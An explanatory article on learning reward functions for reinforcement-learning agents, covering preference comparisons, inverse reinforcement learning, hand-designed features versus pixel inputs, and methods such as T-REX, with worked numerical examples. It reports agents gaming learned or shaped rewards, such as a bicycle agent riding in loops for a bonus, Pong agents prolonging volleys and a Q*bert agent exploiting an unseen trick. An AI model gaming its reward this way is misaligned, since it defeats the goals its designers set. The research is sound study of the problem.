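# Learning reward functions from raw observations or from chosen features

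## What does a learned reward function take as input?

In reward learning, a program infers a rule for scoring an artificial agent's behaviour from what people do, or from which of two behaviours they prefer. The rule, called a reward function, gives a number to a situation, or to a situation together with an action, and training pushes the agent towards whatever makes the numbers large. Programmers can write the rule by hand for a game that keeps score. For chores such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) warns that a simple hand-written reward often yields behaviour that collects the reward without giving people what they wanted. Learning the reward from people is a way round this problem, but *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes learned reward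 functions, usually called reward models, as still only proxies for the objectives people have in mind.

A learned reward function can take as input two or three quantities that an engineer picked, the positions and speeds inside a simulator, or the raw pixels of a screen. The choice affects how much human data the learning needs and which quantities the reward ends up depending on.

### A robot arm and a target

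A standard small test case is *Reacher*, a simulated arm from Gymnasium, a public library of practice environments. The arm has two joints, and its fingertip has to get close to a target placed at random. At every time step, the program that controls the arm, called the agent, receives ten numbers: the cosines and sines of the two joint angles, the coordinates of the target, the speeds at which the two joints turn, and the gap between fingertip and target along each axis. These numbers describe the state, which is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at that moment. An observation is whatever the agent's sensors deliver. In this simulator the observation is close to the state, but with a camera the two would differ more. The agent then outputs an action, here a pair of torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint.

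An episode lasts fifty steps, and the record of its states and actions is called a trajectory. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the return, which is the total reward along a trajectory. Many versions give later rewards slightly less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, just below 1, for every step of delay.

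Reacher's own reward is minus the distance from fingertip to target, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, so it is never above zero. If a step ends with the fingertip 0.15 metres from the target and the agent used torques of 0.5 and −0.5, the reward for that step is −0.15 − 0.05 = −0.20.

To study reward learning, experimenters hide this formula from the learner and treat it as the true reward, which the learned reward should recover. The learner must instead learn from evidence provided by people or by a program that imitates them.

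### Demonstrations and comparisons

One kind of evidence is a demonstration. A person steers the arm to the target several times, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a reward function under which those movements would have been good choices. This works only if the person can steer the arm. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people may be unable to demonstrate good behaviour for a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, even though they can still recognise it.

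Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences used pairwise comparisons. A rater watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to judge. The instructions for Reacher asked for the green dot on the arm to be as close as possible to the red dot, and added that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. The paper also dropped the torque penalty from the true reward in its robot tasks, because a rater cannot see torques in a clip.

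To turn such choices into a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Add up the learned reward over the steps of clip A and call the total R(A); do the same for clip B. The model gives the probability that the rater prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If the totals are −3 and −5, the probability is 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0067), or about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so −103 and −105 also give 88%, and equal totals give 50%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins.

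Training adjusts the reward function so that the model gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.13. If the rater picks B, it is 2.13, and the next update pushes the two totals closer together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. This assumption lowers the 88% to about 84%.

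### From two numbers to 28,224

A feature is a quantity computed from the state or the observation. For Reacher, an engineer who knows the task could supply just two features, the distance to the target and the squared torque.

A reward function can also take the simulator's physical variables as input. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave their reward function 13 numbers for the simulated arm Reacher, eleven from an older version of the observation and two for the torques. The true reward depends on five of them. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a simulated two-legged body, has an observation of 348 numbers. The distinction between features and state is less clear than the labels suggest, because Reacher's designers had already processed the ten numbers in its observation. They converted the simulator's joint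 angles to cosines and sines and calculated the gap to the target.

Raw images are far larger inputs than chosen features. For Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues fed the reward function four successive screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A single screen would not show which way a ball is moving. No pixel value means anything by itself, so the learner has to find the ball, the paddle and the enemy ships as well as learn how much each is worth.

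The size of the input is a separate choice from the kind of function that turns the input into a reward. A weighted sum multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, while a neural network can combine its inputs in far more complicated ways. Either function can take either chosen features or pixels, although people tend to pair weighted sums with features and networks with pixels. Tien and colleagues, for example, applied a network with two hidden layers to their 13 listed numbers. Christiano and colleagues used networks throughout, a small one for the robots' physical state and a convolutional one (the type suited to images) for the game screens. They noted that a simpler function would have been enough for the standard robot tasks, but chose the network so that the same method could also learn behaviours such as a backflip.

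Reacher shows how the two choices interact. A weighted sum of distance and squared torque, with weights −1 and −0.1, reproduces the true reward exactly. No weighted sum of the raw state variables can do this, because the state gives the gap to the target as signed numbers. A sum that increases as the fingertip approaches the target from one side keeps increasing after the fingertip passes it. A neural network could learn the distance from the same state, with enough examples. But a network that receives only the joint speeds can never learn it, however large the network is, because two situations with equal speeds and different distances give it the same input. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the chosen features limit which rewards can be learned, whatever function is applied to them.

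### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even with the right inputs, the evidence usually fits more than one reward function. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup while keeping it away from a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally infer that the person wants the cup upright or just likes curved paths.

More data would rule those two out. Other ambiguities never go away. Doubling every reward changes no decision. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, and so it "explains" any demonstration at all. The standard case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from state s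 to state s′ by action a:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is minus ten times the fingertip's distance from the target, γ is 0.99, and the step that scored −0.20 above moved the fingertip from 0.20 to 0.15 metres away. The potential rises from −2.0 to −1.5, the added term is 0.99 × (−1.5) + 2.0 = 0.515, and the reward for the step becomes 0.315. The reward is now positive instead of negative, but the best policy is unchanged. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why. In the discounted sum of the added terms along a trajectory, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. Discounting shrinks the last one towards zero as the trajectory gets longer, and the first depends only on where the arm started, which the policy does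 not control.

Other kinds of bonus are not safe in this way. In the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely. A potential prevents this because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward apart from rescaling may alter the best policy.

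How much ambiguity remains depends on the type of evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for the limit of infinite data. Demonstrations by a perfect expert leave the reward ambiguous up to every potential-based change and some other changes. Comparisons of short clips can determine the reward of every physically possible step, provided that raters err exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula prescribes. Raters who never err would be less informative, because the error rate shows the size of a preference. A pair that splits raters 88 to 12 is further apart than one that splits them 55 to 45. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, real raters give finite data and do not follow the formula exactly, so these results are upper limits on what a method could extract.

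This ambiguity is harmless as long as all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour wherever the agent will act. Potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour even if the starting state or the transition dynamics change, but other rewards that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the dynamics in deployment differ from those in training, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can take any values, at least if the reward can depend on the state that follows an action.

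### Test accuracy and behaviour

The usual score for a reward learned from comparisons is its test accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that it puts in the right order. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the common definition, which counts one point for each pair in the right order and half a point for a tie, then divides the total by the number of pairs. The weakness of this score is that the test pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs.

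Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the reward is used. A new building or camera can cause it. Reinforcement learning can also cause it, even if the outside world stays the same, because training searches for states where the learned reward is high. If the reward is much too high in states that no clip showed, the search tends to end up there, and tests on the old clips would not have revealed the error. Tien and colleagues trained a reward for Reacher that ordered 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the arm that optimised it reached the target in 10% of trials, compared with 82.7% with the true reward. They named this failure reward misidentification.

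Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem in 2017. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. To address this, they kept asking for comparisons as the policy changed, so that the data covered the new situations the agent reached.

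Accuracy has some use. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a method that also learns how strong each preference is, on three simulated bodies and a traffic-merging task, and its gains in reward accuracy generally came with better policies. Low accuracy is also a clear warning. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, measured three current models and found that on tool use they ordered only 52 to 62% of pairs as people did, where chance is 50%. The source of the test pairs matters a good deal. In experiments on language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a separate benchmark was much less predictive of which reward model would train the better system than accuracy on prompts from the training set, and the correlation for the benchmark was negative.

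*From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends three checks: accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration (whether preferences predicted with 88% probability are correct 88% of the time), and the behaviour that results from optimising the reward. The behavioural check takes the most work because it requires training an agent. A bad result may mean that the reward is wrong or that training failed to optimise a good one. Tien and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by scoring both policies with the learned reward. The arm that missed the target scored 45.0 and the arm trained on the true reward scored 3.4, so training had successfully optimised the learned reward, and the reward itself was wrong.

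An agent can also behave well even though its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behavior looks correct. If A can't be reached after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

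## How is a reward learned from hand-designed features?

The first methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations date from the early 2000s and begin with a short list of features that an engineer has written down. The demonstrations then only have to settle how much each feature is worth. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list of k weights, one per feature, the reward is the weighted sum

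$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify the weights.

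### Feature expectations

A linear reward makes it possible to compare two policies without knowing the weights. Take one feature, add up its discounted values along a trajectory, and average the total over the trajectories that a policy π produces. Doing this for every feature gives a list of k numbers, the policy's feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

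The weights are the same at every time step, so they factor out of the sum, and the policy's expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected return under every linear reward on those features, including the expert's.

An approximate match is nearly as good. The difference in return between expert and learner is w · (μ_E − μ_L). A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1. So if w has length at most 1,

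$$|w \cdot \mu_E - w \cdot \mu_L| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu_E - \mu_L \rVert \le \lVert \mu_E - \mu_L \rVert$$

The loss is at most the distance between the two lists of feature expectations.

Suppose the two features record whether the car is in the right lane and whether it is off the road. Multiplying each feature's discounted total by 1 − γ gives an average between 0 and 1. The expert averages (0.9, 0.1) and the learner (0.8, 0.2), so the difference is (0.1, −0.1), which has length √0.02. If the weight vector w has length at most 1, the learner loses at most about 0.14 of reward per step. The loss is this large only if the true weights are about (0.71, −0.71), which point in the same direction as the difference. With weights of (0.71, 0.71), the learner loses nothing. Without a cap on the length of w, the loss would have no bound, because doubling the weights doubles the loss.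 Abbeel and Ng used a slightly stricter cap, under which the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which lowers the maximum loss here to 0.1.

### Finding a policy that matches

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) framed the problem as finding the reward itself. If the expert's whole policy is known, the rewards must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which ensure that no other action is better than the expert's in any state. Many rewards satisfy them, so Ng and Russell chose the one that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage in value over the next best ones, with a penalty on large rewards. Linear programming solves this efficiently.

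Usually the learner has only recorded trajectories from the expert. For this case, Ng and Russell defined the reward as a weighted sum of features and learned the weights in a loop, as described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). The program starts with a random policy and picks the weights that make the expert outscore the policies found so far by as much as possible. It then trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this version as an important first step, but not very practical or efficient.

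Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but gave up on finding the right reward. Their aim was a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations to estimate μ_E.
2. Pick any policy and measure its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
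5. Otherwise train a policy on those weights by reinforcement learning, measure its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 3.

Step 3 is the same calculation as in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version, the projection method, which can be worked by hand. Let the expert again be at (0.9, 0.1) and the first policy at (0.2, 0.5). The first weights are the difference, (0.7, −0.4), so the reward favours the right lane and penalises leaving the road. The best policy for this reward always stays in the right lane and scores (1, 0). The method then finds the point nearest the expert on the line between the two policies, which is about (0.88, 0.07), and uses the remaining difference, (0.02, 0.03), as the next weights. The weight on leaving the road is now positive,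 so the next reward favours driving off the road, because the nearest point has slightly less off-road driving than the expert.

The weights in the middle of the loop are search directions, not estimates of the expert's values. The agent can reach the point (0.88, 0.07) on average by choosing a policy at random at the start of each drive, with an 85% chance of the right-lane policy and a 15% chance of the first policy. This mixture is within about 0.03 of the expert, so by the bound it loses at most about 0.03 per step, even though no single drive looks like the expert's. To avoid mixtures, a person can inspect the collected policies and choose one. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of these policies is within ε of the expert's return.

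Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. Their formula for how many demonstrations are enough gives about 19,000 for 15 features, an error of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the method needed far fewer in practice. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, the method came close to the expert's return with a few demonstrations, while copying the expert's actions took many more.

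In their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. They ran the loop for 30 rounds and selected a policy by inspection. The result reproduced the style in every case, including the dangerous ones. These are some of the weights behind three of the selected policies:

| Feature | "Nice": avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | "Nasty": hit as many cars as possible | Middle lane, ignoring other cars |
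|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.077 | 0.234 | 0.009 |
| Off road, left | −0.044 | −0.110 | −0.011 |
| Left lane | 0.008 | 0.009 | −0.277 |
| Middle lane | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.813 |
| Right lane | 0.032 | 0.058 | −0.510 |
| Off road, right | −0.004 | −0.006 | −0.015 |

Most of the fitted weights make sense at a glance. But the middle-lane driver was ignoring the other cars, and the fitted reward still gives a small positive reward for hitting them. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory gives no guarantee for any particular set of weights. The experiment also had no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence of success is that the driving looked right and the feature averages were close to the demonstrator's.

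### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations, so matching the expert's does not determine which one to use. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Abbeel and Ng had no principled way to choose. They instead chose, from the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature totals, the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Any distribution with lower entropy would favour some trajectories in ways that the features do not justify.

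If f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along a trajectory ζ, and the environment has no randomness, the distribution with the most entropy has the form

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(w)}$$

where Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The expert can make mistakes, but expensive ones are rare.

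Fitting means choosing the weights that give the demonstrations the highest probability. The logarithm of P(ζ) is w · f(ζ) − log Z(w). As the weights change, the first term has slope f(ζ), and the slope of log Z(w) works out to the average feature totals over all trajectories, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, f(\zeta)$$

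or the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. If the expert shows more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up. At the best weights the two agree, so the guarantee for feature matching applies here too.

For example, a driver might have two routes to the station that are alike except that one has two hard left turns. The driver takes the route without turns on nine of ten trips, so the average is 0.2 hard left turns per trip. With a weight of zero, the model gives each route a probability of 50%, so its average is 1.0. The gradient is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the weight falls. At a weight of about −1.1, the route with turns has a probability of 10%, the model's average is also 0.2, and the fitting stops. A reward of zero everywhere is no longer an acceptable answer, because it fits these ten trips badly.

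Real road networks have too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead worked backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road segment. They needed an approximation for environments with random outcomes. A later version based on causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) present in detail, handles the randomness directly.

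Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments. The 22 features of a route were the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The next-best model, which also learns weights but assigns probabilities turn by turn, reached 77.7%, so much of the gain came from learning weights and only about a point from the maximum-entropy form.

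The turn-by-turn model can give equally good routes different probabilities, a defect that this comparison understates. If three equally good routes lead to a place and two of them share their first stretch, the model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

### The same weights from comparisons

When only two trajectories are possible, the maximum-entropy formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. With a linear reward, the total for clip A is w · f(A), and the probability that a rater prefers A to B simplifies to

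$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (f(A) - f(B))}}$$

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and its inputs are the differences in feature totals. It has no constant term because swapping the two clips must change a probability of 88% to 12%.

In the Reacher example, the features are again distance and squared torque, with true weights of −1 and −0.1. Suppose clip A has a total distance of 2.8 and a total squared torque of 2, while clip B has totals of 4.9 and 1. The feature difference, A minus B, is (−2.1, 1). The weighted difference is 2.1 − 0.1 = 2, so the probability that the rater picks A is 88%. If the rater does pick A, the gradient is the remaining 12% times the feature difference, or about (−0.25, 0.12). As before, the gradient equals observed features minus expected ones, but the observed features now come from the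 chosen clip instead of the expert.

The second number pushes the torque weight upwards, towards rewarding torque, only because the clip with the better distance happened to use more torque. Other pairs have to correct this, ideally pairs that differ in torque and little else. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) builds pairs that differ in only one or two features, with the rest set to zero, on the hypothesis that people judge such pairs more reliably. If the answers contain no errors, the method replaces logistic regression with a linear program, since each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane.

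Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that robotics engineers usually coded the features by hand and used comparisons to determine how much a particular user cared about each one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the same loss as the standard framework, but with a general parameterised reward instead of a weighted sum.

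### What the designer decides

Before fitting a reward, the designer chooses which quantities it can depend on. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this choice crucial. It gave the learner 30 features of an aircraft's flight and used simulated evaluators whose hidden rewards depended on only some of them, so the learner still had to find out which ones mattered.

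The designer also chooses how to encode each quantity as features. Abbeel and Ng rounded the distance to the nearest car to whole car lengths, from −7 to +2, and made each of the ten values a separate feature. A linear reward can then penalise a distance of zero, which is a collision, and give all other distances the same reward. If the distance were a single feature, its one weight would make each extra metre change the reward by the same amount.

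Good features can be hard to find even for toy problems. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) fitted linear rewards by the maximum-entropy method on three small control tasks. For swinging up a pendulum, the true reward depends on squared angle, speed and torque. Rewards learned from the raw state variables led to an average return of −468 and those learned from hand-picked features to −214, compared with −157 for an agent trained on the true reward. For balancing a pole on a cart, hand-picked features reached 93 out of a possible 500. For swinging a two-link arm above a certain height, they scored −500, no better than features picked at random. The researchers had revised their hand-picked features several times. They were promoting a method that chooses features automatically, so they had little reason to make the hand-picked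 ones look good, but the results show that knowing the task is not always enough to choose good features by hand.

The reward does not depend on anything left off the feature list. None of the 22 taxi features measures traffic, so the reward for driving a given mile of road is the same at midnight as at rush hour.

Using hand-designed features makes the learning problem smaller. In their taxi model, Ziebart and colleagues had to estimate only 22 weights, instead of a separate reward for each of 300,000 road segments. People can also interpret the weights, at least when the units are familiar. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), a shopper gives a flight-booking agent a weight of −1 per dollar and −5 per stop, so the agent will pay up to $5 more to avoid a stop. Anyone can check that figure against their own preferences, but they can't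 tell from it that the shopper forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ziebart and colleagues similarly converted their taxi weights into seconds, and found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment on top of the effects of its other features.

The guarantee for feature matching depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the listed features. Abbeel and Ng showed that if part of the true reward can't be expressed this way, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest size of that part in any state. If that size never exceeds 0.05, the learner loses at most an extra 0.1 per step, since the worst case is +0.05 for the expert and −0.05 for the learner at every step. Leaving out an important feature, such as collisions in the two-feature driving example, makes the unexpressed part so large that the guarantee is useless. Giving every state its own feature makes any state-dependent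 reward linear, but on the 128-by-128 grid this requires 16,384 weights instead of 64, and a demonstration in one cell gives no information about the reward in the next.

The guarantee also covers only the learned policy's return in the environment where the learner matched the expert. The weights may be wrong even when the match is perfect, so reusing them elsewhere needs separate evidence. The taxi model's predictions for trips it was not fitted on are one example of such evidence, but those trips were all on the same road network.

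## How is a reward learned directly from images?

A game screen comes with no list of features, so a learner that receives only pixels has to discover its own, usually with a convolutional network. The basic methods date from 2015 to 2019.

### From pixels to one number

For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used a small network that takes a stack of four screens, each 84 by 84 pixels, as input. The first layer has 16 filters, each a block of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels on all four screens. The network multiplies these weights by the pixels beneath them, adds up the results, moves the filter three pixels along and repeats this across the whole screen. Each filter produces a map of where a small pattern occurs, such as a bright dot moving to the right. Three more layers apply filters 5, 3 and 3 cells wide to the previous layer's maps in the same way, so they can respond to arrangements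 such as a dot just above a paddle. The network then condenses the maps into 64 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those.

The last step is again a linear reward on features, but training must now find the 64 features too. If the filters do not extend past the edge of the screen, the network has roughly 64,000 adjustable weights, compared with 22 in the taxi model. The one built-in assumption that helps training is that each filter can use the same weights everywhere on the screen, so what it learns about a ball in one corner also applies in the others.

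Each choice the rater makes between two clips trains all the weights. When the rater picks clip A, the update raises the reward of every step in A and lowers that of every step in B. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus applied layer by layer, converts this into a small change to each weight, including those in the first filters. The rater's answer doesn't show which moment or pixels mattered, but a filter that follows the ball helps to predict many comparisons, so the updates keep reinforcing it. With enough pairs, the updates don't consistently reinforce a filter for something that differed by chance in a few of them.

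Game rewards also tend to change abruptly, whereas rewards in robot tasks usually change smoothly with distance or speed. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, give the example of a shooting game in which a shot that touches the target scores and a shot one pixel away scores nothing, so the network has to learn a sharp boundary.

### Comparing clips of Atari games

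Earlier work on learning from comparisons had assumed a linear reward on hand-coded features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues dropped the features and trained the reward network and the agent together:

1. An untrained policy plays the game, and a rater compares 500 pairs of clips from this play. The reward network trains on these answers first, so that the agent does not settle into bad habits by following an untrained reward.
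2. The agent plays and improves its policy by reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. The program rescales these to a fixed spread, because comparisons leave the scale of the reward open.
3. The program cuts the agent's play into clips of 25 time steps, or 1.7 seconds, and assembles ten times as many candidate pairs as the rater will see. It keeps the pairs on which three separately trained reward networks disagree most.
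4. The rater answers, typically within three to five seconds. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the rater could not judge.
5. The three networks train on the answers with the Bradley-Terry penalty, and the agent receives the average of their rescaled outputs as its reward.

Steps 2 to 5 run continuously and in parallel. A group of networks like the three here is called an ensemble. If its members give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the rater's answer will be informative, but if they give 86%, 88% and 90%, it probably won't be. Christiano and colleagues called this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks using it to choose pairs worked worse than choosing them at random.

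Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. The program uses the left-out answers to check for overfitting and adjusts a penalty on large weights accordingly. It trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that the reward reflects the agent's current behavior. The rate of new questions falls over time, and after five million frames it is half what it was at the start.

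The experimenters also removed other sources of information about the goal. They blacked out the on-screen score and hid the end of each episode from the agent, since a signal that the game is over reveals that something bad has happened.

Human raters answered 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, which took about five hours per game. The clips they saw made up roughly half a percent of the agent's 50 million steps. For comparison, the experimenters trained other agents on either answers generated from the true score or the true score itself. With 3,300 generated answers, the agents for *BeamRider* and *Pong* matched or came close to those trained on the score. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, they improved a lot but never reached that level. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer generated answers.

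With human raters, the agent failed to beat the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, it did better than an agent trained with the same algorithm on the true score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the score increases only once the agent has passed the car. These are single runs, so the differences between games may be partly luck.

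The method could also teach goals that the game doesn't score. After about 1,300 comparisons, an agent in *Enduro* learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It had trouble when the background changed, which would be less of a problem if the reward's only input were the distance to the next car.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

The 2017 method needs a rater throughout training. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, collected all the human input before training. Their method, T-REX, starts with a few recordings ranked from worst to best, and even the best can show poor play. It needs only the screens, not the player's actions.

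For most of the Atari games, T-REX used 12 recordings of complete games by a partly trained agent, ranked by their true scores. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, too few to train a convolutional network. T-REX therefore cuts out 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long, and assumes that the snippet from the higher-ranked recording is better. This assumption is sometimes false, since a good game has dull stretches, but it is true often enough across thousands of pairs. The snippet from the better game must start no earlier than the other one, which avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the late stages of a bad one. The network and the penalty are almost the same as in the 2017 method. After the reward is learned, it stays fixed, and an agent trains on it for 50 million frames.

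An agent trained this way can outscore the recordings it learned from. If the reward network has learned what distinguishes a score of 10 from a score of 30, it may also give a higher reward to play that would score 200. Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, so an agent gains little reward by playing better than the demonstrator. T-REX beat its best recording in seven of eight games. It scored 221 in *Breakout*, where the best recording scored 32, and 587 in *Enduro*, where the best recording scored 84. These scores are averages for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

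In the game *Hero*, however, T-REX scored zero, although the best recording had 13,235 points. In *Pong* the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner, much like the endless volleys that Christiano and colleagues got when they collected all their comparisons at the start. The rule about starting times may have contributed, because it trains the network to rate later-looking screens higher. In *Q\*bert* the agent scored 32,346, forty times the best recording, even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick that none of the recordings contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, so its high score is weak evidence that the reward was right.

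Brown and colleagues also replaced the true rankings with judgements from paid online workers. The workers agreed with the true order for 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the recordings in five of eight games.

### Demonstrations on a map

Inverse reinforcement learning had taken up neural networks before either of these methods. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum in the maximum-entropy method with a network. The gradient has two factors:

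$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s} \big(\mu_D(s) - E[\mu(s)]\big)\, \frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here θ is the network's weights, μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrations visit state s, and E[μ(s)] is the expected frequency of visits under the current reward. If the expert crosses a map cell in 60% of trips and the model predicts 20%, the first factor is 0.4. Backpropagation computes the second factor, which gives the changes to the weights that would raise this cell's reward. The rewards of cells with similar surroundings also rise, because the network applies the same filters to them. With a linear reward, the second factor is the list of feature values, and the formula reduces to the expert's feature totals minus the learner's.

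Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on two artificial grid worlds. In *Objectworld*, coloured objects are scattered over a 32 by 32 grid. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of the first colour and two cells of the second, a negative reward if it is close only to the first, and zero reward otherwise. In *Binaryworld*, every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four cells in the three-by-three block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine cells' colours can't reproduce this reward, because it rises and then drops sharply as the number of blue cells increases.

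In the main experiments, the network received ready-made features, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour. In a further test, the input for each cell included only that cell's contents, and the network had to work out all spatial information with 3 by 3 filters in its first two layers. With enough demonstrations, it approached the performance of the network with ready-made features, but it needed more of them to be equally accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues plotted the difference but did not give a number in their text. Their sample reconstructions with ready-made features used 64 demonstrations in *Objectworld* and 128 in *Binaryworld*. The demonstrations were synthetic, with 30% random actions mixed in.

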